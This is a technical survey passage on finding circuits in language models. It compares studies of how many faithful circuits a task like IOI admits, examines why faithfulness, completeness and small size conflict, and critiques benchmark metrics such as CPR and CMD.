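A fairer test would leave the early steps running and remove only the components that write the answer. Wang and colleagues did this when they knocked out the three name movers and kept everything before them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also looks for backups while its chosen components are knocked out. In the animacy circuits, the later MLPs contribute most directly to the choice between living and non-living, so a search for backups could start by knocking those out.

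## Can one task have many different circuits?

Studies that let circuits share parts have found a great many circuits for the same task. The animacy study searched for a second circuit and failed, but that circuit couldn't share any edges with the first, so the failure doesn't show that a task has only one circuit.

### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) answered the question for networks small enough to search exhaustively. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one value for its parameters. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria.

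A small network trained to compute XOR had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, with 18 connections in total. When every possible circuit was run as a network of its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, 85 made no errors. On average, there were 535.8 ways to interpret the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates consistent with their activations, so the network has more than 45,000 explanations that fit perfectly. Another network trained on the same task had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations.

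The count of 85 overstates the variety, because a perfect circuit can contain useless parts. If a circuit has one connection that has no effect, the versions with and without it both count, and ten such connections would turn one circuit into 1,024. In the six-component XOR model, 16 circuits were faithful but only five were subset-minimal. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation of the network.

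Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. The larger figure is an undercount because the search skipped circuits that used 70% or more of the network. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models may therefore have less room for spare circuits, since they have far more tasks to fit into their components.

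The largest network in the study distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues couldn't enumerate all its circuits, but they found 3,209 in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. They take this as a sign that the problem persists in larger networks, but the layers they enumerated have only three neurons each.

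### A penalty for reusing edges

A language model has too many circuits to enumerate, but a search can look for circuits that differ from those already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, do this by extending DiscoGP, the method from Yu and colleagues that trains a mask over the edges. Each edge e has a trainable number l(e), and the mask keeps the edge with probability σ(l(e)), where σ is the logistic function. DiscoGP already penalizes poor performance, a large number of edges, and a model that still works once the circuit is gone. Chen and colleagues add a fourth penalty, proportional to

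(1/|E|) · (sum of σ(l(e)) over all edges e in R),

where R contains the edges of circuits found earlier and |E| is the number of edges in the graph. The formula gives the expected share of the graph that the new circuit reuses. The search can still keep an old edge if the edge improves performance enough to outweigh the penalty.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits that both choose the right name on every prompt.

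| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the graph | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other datasets, covering grammatical agreement and Python docstrings, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5% on IOI. A researcher who ran only those two searches might well conclude they were converging on the same circuit.

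The 4.1% overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. The search kept 96 shared edges despite a penalty on each one, so some of them are probably hard to do without.

The same is true of their larger experiment, in which they repeated the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and just 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But even three random sets of this size would be expected to share less than one edge, so 11 edges shared by 20 circuits can't be a coincidence. The number of shared edges also stopped falling once it reached 11 at the sixteenth circuit. The circuits seem to share a small core, but most of their edges vary.

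How different two circuits look also depends on whether one compares edges or nodes. Circuits A and B overlap by 64.2% in their nodes, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes. For the docstring task, the node overlap is 93.0%. So the circuits mostly use the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently.

An appendix reports the same 20 searches on Pythia-160M, a model similar in size to GPT-2 small. For IOI, the circuits shared 39 edges, though their average accuracy was only 79.6%. The evidence from penalized searches comes from these two small models.

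### Why both circuits can pass the complement test

Removing circuit A reduces the model to chance performance, and so does removing circuit B. If the two circuits shared no edges, removing A would leave all of B in place, and B can do the task alone. The model could then fail only if the roughly 30,000 edges in neither circuit interfered with B. Such interference is impossible if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding edges never lowers it. In that case A, as a blocking set, must share at least one edge with B.

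The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits explain the result without any interference. They do the task alone with over 90% accuracy, and three of them are enough for 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues removed only these three edges from the full model, its accuracy fell to 31.2%. Removing any of the 20 circuits removes all three, so the resulting drop in accuracy gives no information about the other 900 or so edges.

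This weakens the case for calling the circuits complete, the term Chen and colleagues use for circuits that pass the complement test. It also weakens the claim that each circuit supports the task independently, because removing one circuit also removes essential parts of the others.

They argue that the alternative circuits, unlike dormant backups, are already active during normal operation. Running each circuit alone can't show this, because knocking out the rest of the model may activate a dormant backup. A researcher would have to measure what each circuit contributes in the intact model.

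### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 common edges exhaustively for the smallest set that still does the task. The three edges they found form a single path:

1. from the input to the first MLP;
2. from the first MLP to the value input of head 10.7, which determines what the head copies;
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

With everything else set to zero, this path gives the right name on 86.7% of IOI prompts. This is surprising because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of "Mary" in the intact model.

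The zeros probably explain how the head can now produce the right answer. The inputs that determine where the head attends receive nothing, so it should give every token the same weight. If it still lowers the logit of each word it attends to, it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. This would work whichever name comes first, and it doesn't require name movers, S-inhibition heads or induction heads. One could check this explanation from the head's attention weights. If it is right, the three-edge circuit scores well by a method the intact model doesn't use, so it doesn't describe how that model does the task.

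Chen and colleagues then removed the three edges from the full model in every combination.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no edge is indispensable. The main text says the single edges were removed "within the three-edge sheaf" (a sheaf is their term for a circuit that works by itself), but according to the table's caption, they were removed from the full model. This matters because removing any edge from the three-edge circuit cuts the only path to the output and reduces its accuracy to chance. The circuit therefore badly fails knockout completeness. With one edge as K, the model scores about 99.9% and the circuit about 50%.

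The pattern in the table is hard to explain. If three edges lie on one path, cutting one stops the signal, and cutting another should do no further harm along that path. A model that still works after losing any one of three parts, but fails after losing any two, looks more like a majority vote between parallel components.

The edges have other uses, since many later components read from the first MLP, and head 10.7 can influence the output through later layers. But these uses hardly explain why cutting the second and third edges together lowers accuracy here from 100% to 31.6%. Both edges belong to head 10.7, so knocking out the whole head would remove everything they carry. When Wang and colleagues knocked out that head in their circuit, using means as the replacement values, the score went up.

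Cutting the input to the first MLP causes a drop of only 0.1 points, which is also surprising because knocking out that MLP altogether made the model prefer the wrong name in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The MLP still receives the output of the first layer's heads, which may be enough.

A model that had simply lost the ability to do the task would score about 50% by guessing, not 31%, so some information about the right name must survive. In the appendix on the common edges, Chen and colleagues explain how they intersected the circuits and dropped edges that weren't on a path from input to output, but they don't explain the table. The four nearly identical values for two or more missing edges could come from a real property of the model or from the evaluation, and someone could check which by using the public code.

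### Are the three edges dispensable together?

The three edges seem indispensable for ordinary IOI. Removing them from the circuits found with the penalty lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and when Chen and colleagues banned all three from the search, DiscoGP found no circuit above 80%. They then split the prompts into two sets, one with the indirect object first ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to") and one with it second ("John and Mary ... John gave a drink to"). For each set separately, the search found sparse circuits that worked well without the three edges. Chen and colleagues conclude that the edges only look indispensable because researchers treat IOI as a single task.

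But splitting the prompts changes what a circuit has to do. If the right answer is always the first name, a circuit can score 100% by always choosing the first name, without detecting that "John" occurs twice. In the other set, it can always choose the second name. Only the mixture of both orders requires a circuit to detect the repetition. The split experiment would be evidence against a common core only if its circuits also worked when the names were swapped. Such a circuit would work on the mixture, which would contradict the failed search there.

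### How much depends on the test?

The test of DiscoGP's circuits is lenient in that a circuit only has to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. It doesn't have to match the model's logit difference or its other predictions. But the test is also harsh, because the missing edges are set to zero, which can make a head behave in ways it never does in the model.

Two other methods, ACDC and Edge Pruning, show how much these choices affect the overlap. ACDC has to test the heads within a layer in some order, although their numbering is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues shuffled that order and kept everything else fixed. As with B1 and B2, the order decides which of two interchangeable heads stays in the circuit. Edge Pruning trains a mask as DiscoGP does, but fills missing edges with values from another prompt. Chen and colleagues compared its usual objective, matching the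 model's full output distribution, with one that rewards only the correct answer.

| Method on IOI | Setting | Average edges | Edges common to all runs | Common edges as a share of the average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Values from another prompt | 353 | 174 | 49% |
| ACDC | Zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 14% |
| Edge Pruning | Match the full output | 499 | 226 | 45% |
| Edge Pruning | Right answer only | 320 | 35 | 11% |

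With either method, circuits share nearly half their edges in the stricter or more natural setting, and few in the other. The lowest overlap between any two Edge Pruning circuits was 34.0% when they had to match the full output and 6.4% when they didn't. For docstrings, the figures were 34.4% and 10.9%.

Chen and colleagues argue that matching the full output forces a search to keep edges unrelated to the task, such as those that set the probabilities of irrelevant words. That probably accounts for some of the extra agreement. But we would also expect extra agreement if a weak test accepts circuits that a stronger test would reject. DiscoGP combines zeros with an accuracy objective, so its very low overlap comes from the most permissive combination. An informative next experiment would apply the overlap penalty while requiring circuits to match the full output with values from another prompt.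 Chen and colleagues could not add the penalty directly because of how Edge Pruning controls sparsity.

Even in the stricter settings, on average more than half of a circuit's edges are missing from the circuit found in at least one other run. How many circuits a task has depends on the test, but all of these tests allow more than one.

### A proof by counting

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. They assume that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the model's output on each prompt, and that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. A graph with E edges contains "E choose s" possible circuits of s edges. They divide the space of possible outputs into small boxes of width δ. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must land in the same box, so their outputs are nearly the same. With enough circuits per box,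 two of them must also share few edges. And if the model's answer always scores higher than the alternatives by more than twice the remaining error, a small difference in the outputs can't change that answer.

The argument is intuitive, but it doesn't establish much about real circuits. It shows that two circuits have nearly the same output, but it only assumes that every circuit is faithful, meaning that its logits stay close to the model's. The contributions also come from a linear approximation around the full model, although the circuits in the experiments leave out about 97% of the model's edges.

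The counting argument also works only when the test compares few numbers. There are at least 2ᴰ boxes, where D is the number of prompts times the number of outputs compared on each. The proof counts one edge per head or MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. There can therefore be more circuits than boxes only if the test compares fewer than 156 numbers, such as the logits of two names on up to 77 prompts. The real graph has far more edges, but for circuits of 1,000 edges the limit is about 6,400 numbers, fewer than the logits for the model's full vocabulary on a single prompt.

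So the proof applies best to tests that use only a small part of the output. It fits the Edge Pruning results well, because the more of the output a circuit has to match, the fewer circuits can match it by coincidence.

### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges don't necessarily use different mechanisms. A late attention head that uses a word's identity can get it from the token embedding, the first MLP or a head that copies the word. Replacing one of these edges with another changes the circuit but may leave the computation largely unchanged. Chen and colleagues call their circuits distinct mechanisms because their edges differ and their connections are spread differently across the layers, but neither fact shows what the circuits compute.

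Makou and colleagues (June 2026) argue against treating circuits with different edges as different mechanisms. (Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.) Their main task is to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, so after A B C D ... A B C, the model should continue with D. They kept the task fixed and varied how often the tokens occurred in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each band and the control in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

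The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands. Edges found in only one band also helped in the others, and a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. They also replaced internal activations from one band with those from another and found them interchangeable. Structural differences alone are therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words by different means. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, the circuits also had different edges that transferred well, and a shared core accounted for nearly all of the performance.

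Finding no differences would mean little if the tests couldn't detect them, so Makou and colleagues checked the tests on small transformers trained on an artificial task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to either copy from the prompt or give a memorized answer. In six models, direct knockouts confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests could reliably detect accuracy advantages as small as 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, for a circuit's own band, but could have missed smaller ones.

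This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, because Makou and colleagues never tried to make their circuits differ, and copying is a simpler task than IOI. Both groups agree that a search returns one of many possible circuits. They disagree about whether the circuits are competing mechanisms or different samples of one mechanism, and only the later study includes tests relevant to that question. Applying the same approach to circuits A and B would mean testing whether the heads they share carry the same information in both, and whether activations from one can replace those in the other.

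### From one prompt to the next

A task can also seem to have several circuits because the model uses different components on different prompts. Li and Subramani tested this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each task, they extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by keeping the top 10% of nodes, and defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

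They measured two properties. Consistency is how much of a single prompt's circuit lies in the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's circuit. They measured each property with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate each node's effect without knocking out the nodes one by one.

| | Heads and MLPs: EAP-IG / RelP | Single MLP neurons: EAP-IG / RelP |
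|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Specificity, in points of accuracy | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs are nearly the same across prompts for a given task, but also across different tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Addition was the main exception. Across the models, removing the components that were in addition's circuit but not in the circuit of the task it was paired with cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by only 25% on the other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are much more specific to their task, but hardly any neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Circuits made of features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like those made of neurons.

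These results make the 64% node overlap between circuits A and B less informative. Two circuits may share most of their heads and MLPs because they use the same mechanism, or because nearly every circuit in the model includes those components.

The choice of method also matters a lot. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, while those that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 23%. A difference between two published circuits may therefore come more from the methods than from the model. These results don't establish that one task has two different faithful circuits, because Li and Subramani's main tests remove circuits and don't check whether they can do the task alone.

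Some variation between prompts seems systematic. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fell into families, each shared by a group of prompts. If a model handles these groups differently, a single circuit for IOI has to combine several smaller ones, and two searches could combine them differently. A researcher could test for this by finding a circuit for each group and running it on the other groups, including prompts with the names in the opposite order.

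## Why do faithfulness, completeness and small size conflict?

A redundant task has many faithful circuits, and most of them are incomplete because they leave the alternatives out. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, the 2025 paper that describes circuits in terms of logic gates, works out what each criterion costs in a model with four components. The model's output is

(A1 AND A2) + (A3 OR A4).

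Each bracket is worth 1, so the intact model scores 2. A1 and A2 contribute only when both are present, whereas either A3 or A4 is enough on its own. The table shows the scores of some circuits and of the model without each one. A circuit passes the complement test if the model scores 0 without it.

| Circuit | Score of the circuit | Score of the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 and A3 | 2 | 1 |
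| A1, A3 and A4 | 1 | 0 |
| A1 and A2 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

The circuit {A1, A2, A3} is perfectly faithful, but removing it leaves A4, which still scores 1, so the circuit fails the complement test. The circuit {A1, A3, A4} passes that test because removing it leaves only A2, which has no effect without A1. But this circuit isn't faithful, because A1 has no effect without A2 and the circuit scores only 1. Only the set of all four passes both tests.

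### Which edges does each test need?

The general result adds a third type, the ADDER gate, which sums its inputs so that each contributes separately.

| | AND gate | OR gate | ADDER gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest faithful circuit | All inputs | Any one input | All inputs |
| Smallest circuit that passes the complement test | Any one input | All inputs | All inputs |

The rows mirror each other because an AND gate breaks when it loses any one input, while an OR gate breaks only when it loses all of them. Suppose a task depends on an AND gate with m inputs, an OR gate with n inputs and an ADDER gate with p inputs. A faithful circuit then needs at least m + 1 + p edges, a circuit that passes the complement test needs at least 1 + n + p, and a circuit that meets both conditions needs at least m + n + p.

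The paper calls passing the complement test "completeness", but Wang and colleagues define completeness differently. Under their definition, the circuit {A1, A3, A4} has an incompleteness score of 1 even with K empty, because it isn't faithful. {A1, A2, A3} gets the same score with K = {A3}. Knockout completeness implies faithfulness, so its only drawback is that it requires a larger circuit.

### Why does a search find only some of the edges?

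Most searches start from the model's run on an ordinary prompt and replace components' outputs with values from a twin prompt. The paper calls this noising. Denoising starts from the run on the twin prompt and restores the ordinary values. In the four-component model, changing one component at a time gives these scores.

| Component changed | Noising, starting from 2 | Denoising, starting from 0 |
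|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 |
| A3 | 2 | 1 |
| A4 | 2 | 1 |

Noising misses A3 and A4 because the OR gate stays on when only one of them is corrupted. Denoising finds both, since restoring either one switches the gate on. But it misses A1 and A2, because restoring one has no effect while the other still has the wrong value. Inputs to an ADDER gate have a visible effect under both noising and denoising.

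How much a noising search misses depends on the method. ACDC keeps whichever of A3 and A4 it tests second, because it doesn't restore edges it has already removed. Edge Pruning also keeps one of the two, because its objective rewards faithfulness and penalizes extra edges. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect with all the others intact, so it finds neither and returns {A1, A2}, which fails both tests.

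The paper's remedy is to search in both directions at once. It looks for a circuit C of a given size that minimizes the sum of two divergences:

- on the ordinary prompt, the divergence between the model's output and its output when everything outside C has twin-prompt values;
- on the twin prompt, the divergence between the model's output and its output when everything outside C has ordinary values.

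The second divergence is another form of the complement test. Setting C to its twin-prompt values knocks it out, while the rest of the model runs normally. The divergence is small only if the rest of the model does no better than it would on the twin prompt.

For ACDC, the researchers add the two changes in divergence and prune an edge if the sum is below a threshold. For EAP, they add the two gradient estimates. For Edge Pruning, training one mask on both terms can make the gradients interfere, so they train two masks and average them, according to the appendix. The combined search at most doubles the computing time, whereas the time needed to test every combination of components doubles with each component added.

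### What did it change in GPT-2 small?

The researchers tried all three methods on IOI, the greater-than task and grammatical agreement, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. They then removed each circuit and measured how well the rest of the model did the task. These are the accuracies for IOI, where a circuit counts as more complete if removing it leaves a lower accuracy.

| Edges in the circuit | ACDC: noising / denoising / both | EAP: noising / denoising / both | Edge Pruning: noising / denoising / both |
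|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% / 68% / 63% | 74% / 53% / 51% | 76% / 67% / 66% |
| 1,000 | 40% / 34% / 33% | 39% / 29% / 26% | 32% / 27% / 26% |
| 5,000 | 26% / 22% / 21% | 29% / 13% / 9% | 21% / 11% / 11% |

The combined search beats noising everywhere, and at 5,000 edges the gain is largest for EAP, as the theory predicts. Removing a combined EAP circuit of 1,000 edges does more damage than removing a noising circuit of 5,000 edges. But denoising alone does nearly as well as the combination, and both optimize for the measure in the table. That measure has no lower limit, so a circuit scores better if the rest of the model is systematically wrong without it than if the rest only guesses.

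In a small appendix table, the researchers report Wang and colleagues' incompleteness score for circuits from five runs of each search, using divergence as the measure of performance and 30 randomly sampled sets K of two to five nodes. The average was 1.2 for ACDC, 1.3 for EAP and 1.6 for Edge Pruning, but 0.3 for the combined search. They present these figures as evidence that random sampling is too noisy to use, since the scores vary a lot with fewer samples. But the combined search didn't optimize for small knockouts inside the circuit, so the difference is better evidence for the method than the complement test is. The averages still don't measure the worst case, because nobody searched for the most damaging K.

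Combined circuits also vary less between runs. The researchers ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For 1,000-edge circuits on IOI, combined circuits disagreed on 22 fewer edges than noising circuits with ACDC, 90 fewer with Edge Pruning and 5 fewer with EAP. This makes sense if ACDC and Edge Pruning pick one OR edge arbitrarily and EAP picks none. But two circuits of that size can disagree on up to 2,000 edges, and the paper reports only the reductions, not the totals, so the combined circuits may still differ a great deal.

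The combined search did not generally make circuits more faithful. An earlier version of *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* acknowledges that this makes it hard to show that its circuits are superior, and that its contribution is largely theoretical. The later version leaves out this acknowledgment but still reports nearly equal faithfulness. That is to be expected, because by the paper's own result a faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate, and ACDC and Edge Pruning already keep one. EAP keeps none, and the combined search did make its circuits more faithful.

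Completeness matters more when the aim is to remove an ability. In a toy experiment, the researchers looked for the circuit behind a model's harmful responses to a set of questions, then removed it. The model's accuracy at reproducing those responses fell from 92.7% to 29.2% without EAP's circuit, to 31.4% without Edge Pruning's and to 13.2% without the combined one. The comparison doesn't include the model's other abilities, so part of the drop could come from general damage to the model.

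### Do real components fall into three types?

The paper labels an edge AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search does, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels on IOI, the researchers took pairs of edges into the same node and measured the node's effect on the output.

| Label | Both edges kept | One kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0 |
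| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0 |

The fit is very good, partly because of how the edges were selected. An edge gets the label OR because removing it alone had little effect and restoring it alone had a large one, and the table measures nearly the same thing.

Comparing the labels with the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to heads provides more independent support. The inputs to an AND gate mostly have different roles. Induction heads, for example, need signals from both the duplicate token heads and the previous token heads. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always have the same role, as when several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head. We would expect this if OR gates connect interchangeable parts.

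But the labels also depend on the search threshold. Suppose two edges contribute 1 together and 0.7 each alone. Removing one while the other is present lowers the total by 0.3, and restoring one while the other is absent raises it by 0.7. With a threshold of 0.2, both searches find the edges, so they count as ADDER. With a threshold of 0.5, only denoising finds them, so they count as OR. Such cases are probably common, because backup heads usually compensate only in part.

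To avoid mislabelling ADDER edges, the paper sets the thresholds so that the noising and denoising circuits are about the same size. If the sizes are exactly equal, the number of AND edges must equal the number of OR edges in any network. The share of ADDER edges can still differ between methods. ACDC finds the three types in nearly equal numbers, while Edge Pruning finds mostly ADDER edges.

An edge's label can also change if researchers knock out nodes instead of edges. The paper's ADDER circuit for IOI includes the edges from the three name movers to the output, which is almost inevitable because the residual stream sums the heads' outputs. Cutting one of those edges doesn't change what later heads read from the name mover, so the backup name movers don't activate. Knocking out the name movers themselves does activate the backups, and the two groups of heads then behave more like inputs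 to an OR gate.

Some structures don't fit any of the three types. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't recognize XOR gates, but argue that the three labels cover every edge in their circuits. That is true, but a label can still be misleading. In the six-component XOR model, removing any one of v1 to v5 changes the output, and so does restoring any one of them alone. The method would label all five ADDER, which implies that a faithful circuit needs them all, although {v1} is enough.

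Nested gates are a problem even without XOR. Take Wang and colleagues' example of two parallel circuits, with two components in each:

(P1 AND P2) OR (Q1 AND Q2).

Removing any single component from the intact model changes nothing, and neither does restoring any single component from the twin prompt. EAP would therefore find nothing in either direction. Combined ACDC does better because it keeps its earlier removals in place. If it tests the components in the order written, it drops P1 and keeps the other three.

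The resulting circuit, {P2, Q1, Q2}, does the task alone, and removing it from the model leaves only P1, which can't do the task. The circuit therefore passes the faithfulness and complement tests, but it fails knockout completeness. Knocking out K = {Q1} drops the circuit's score to 0 but leaves the model's at 1, because the model still has both P1 and P2. So even a search in both directions can miss a component, here P1, that matters after a knockout.

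### Which of these conflicts are real?

Completeness conflicts with having the fewest components whenever a model has redundant components. In the model with A, B1 and B2, a faithful circuit needs two components and a complete one needs three. A better search method can't remove this conflict, because a circuit must include the third component to be complete but leave it out to be as small as possible.

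Completeness is compatible with minimality as Wang and colleagues define it, because a backup passes their test when K, the set of components already knocked out, includes the component it replaces. In the four-component model, removing A3 after A4 lowers the score by 1, so A3 passes, and by symmetry so does A4. The other two pass with K empty. The whole model is therefore faithful, complete and minimal, even though a smaller circuit is also faithful.

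Some circuit always meets all three criteria, at least if scores are exact. We can find one by starting with the whole model, which is complete. If it contains a component v whose minimality score is 0 for every K, removing v doesn't change how the circuit performs under any knockout, so the smaller circuit is complete too. Repeating this until no such component is left gives a circuit that is complete, and therefore faithful, and in which every component passes the minimality test.

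The argument weakens once researchers ignore small effects, because a long series of removals with small effects can make a circuit incomplete. The IOI circuit, for example, contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. If each removal could change the score by up to 1% of the model's performance, removing the other 118 heads could change it by 118% in the worst case.

Van Breda and Acar's test, which removes one component at a time, conflicts with completeness because it rejects every circuit that contains both A3 and A4. Whether minimality and completeness are compatible therefore depends on the definition of minimality.

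### Components that lower the score

Both faithfulness and completeness require a circuit to match the model, which isn't the same as performing well. Suppose a model has a component G that adds 3 to the score and a component N that subtracts 1, so the model scores 2.

| Circuit | Score of the circuit | Score of the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| G | 3 | −1 |
| G and N | 2 | 0 |

A researcher who wants the best performance would choose {G}. This circuit also does better on a complement test that requires only a low score, since −1 is below 0. But its faithfulness gap is 1, and it is also incomplete, because with K = {G} the circuit scores 0 while the model scores −1. Adding N closes both gaps but lowers the circuit's performance by a third. N is like the negative heads in the IOI circuit.

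*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, reports that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some look for the components that improve performance, and others look for every component with a measurable effect. Still others search for the second but score for the first. The benchmark therefore scores circuits separately on each.

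### Scoring circuits of every size

MIB also avoids choosing a single size. For each method, it builds circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. It measures the performance of each on the usual scale from 0 (the empty circuit) to 1 (the whole model). If f(k) is the result for the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two metrics are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

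with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. It should be high, and it rewards methods that find helpful components early and leave harmful ones out. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1. It should be close to 0, and it penalizes a circuit that outperforms the model as much as one that falls short.

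Neither CPR nor CMD measures completeness. In the model (A1 AND A2) + (A3 OR A4), the best ranking adds A3 first, then A1 and A2, and A4 last. Its faithfulness with one, two, three and four components is 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which gives a CPR of 0.625 and a CMD of 0.375. A ranking that adds A4 right after A3 gets 0.5 on both. The benchmark therefore gives better scores to methods that rank the redundant component last, even though a complete circuit must include it.

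Small circuits have very little influence on CMD. The trapezoidal rule that MIB uses gives a weight of 0.4 to the circuit with half the edges and 0.0075 to the one with 1% of the edges. If every circuit with 1% of the edges or fewer failed completely, CMD would rise by only about 0.014. Yet researchers usually publish circuits with 1–2% of the edges.

The best method in the original benchmark was EAP-IG-inputs, a version of EAP that averages gradients over several inputs between the ordinary prompt and its twin. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams tried to improve on such methods. Here are some of the results for IOI.

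| Method | CMD: GPT-2 small / Gemma-2 2B | CPR: GPT-2 small / Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.25 / 0.30 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 0.04 | 1.85 / 3.20 |
| Stable edges, chosen by integer programming | 0.02 / 0.04 | 1.89 / 3.01 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 / not run | 2.43 / not run |

A CPR of 3.20 means that the circuits' logit difference, averaged over sizes, was more than three times the model's. Those circuits would have a CMD of at least 2.20, so the CMD of 0.04 must come from different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed effect, which leaves harmful edges until last, and for CMD they rank them by magnitude. The same scores therefore produce both circuits that closely match the model and circuits that outperform it.

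The entry in the third row is also meant to handle edges that help on some prompts and hurt on others. It estimates the scores repeatedly on resampled training data and drops edges whose scores don't have a consistent sign. It then fills a set share of the circuit with the most helpful edges and chooses the rest by magnitude. Researchers can change that share to adjust the balance between performance and imitation. Arad and colleagues suggest that this makes circuits behave more like the whole model, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, its CMD was worse than that of plain EAP (0.45 compared with 0.09).

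CMD can also give a method a worse score for ranking components correctly. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method that correctly identifies strong negative components will add them to the circuit early, which lowers f. Suppose a model has one component worth −2 and four worth +1, for a total of 2. Ranking by magnitude puts the negative component first, so the smallest circuit has f = −1, which is further from 1 than the empty circuit's f = 0, even though the ranking is correct. The objection is a fair defense of the ranking method, but the small circuit is still a bad imitation of the model, and a researcher shouldn't publish it as an explanation.

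MIB includes one model whose true circuit is known, because it was trained to implement IOI in a particular way. A method's score on this model measures how well it ranks the true edges above the others, where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. Measuring each edge's effect exactly, by patching one edge at a time, scored only 0.28, though it had an excellent CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues say they used fewer examples for it because it is slow. They also note that it tests each edge independently, so it may not predict what happens when several are removed together. Either way, a good CMD in one model doesn't show that a method would recover the right edges in another.

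Researchers still use these metrics. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD scores for Llama 3.1, but notes that MIB's graph of heads and MLPs is much coarser than the components studied in the rest of the paper.

### Does training for sparsity ease the conflict?

Everything so far takes the trained network as given. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead changes the training, forcing most of the model's weights to be exactly zero so that each component can connect to only a few others. The study then prunes the sparse model and a dense one with similar prediction loss, and compares the smallest circuits it can find for a set of simple tasks. The sparse model's circuits are about 16 times smaller on average.

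This improves the trade-off between faithfulness and size but doesn't remove it. The study's circuits could reach any desired accuracy, but only with more edges. Still, reaching the same accuracy with a sixteenth of the edges is a big help to anyone reading the circuit.

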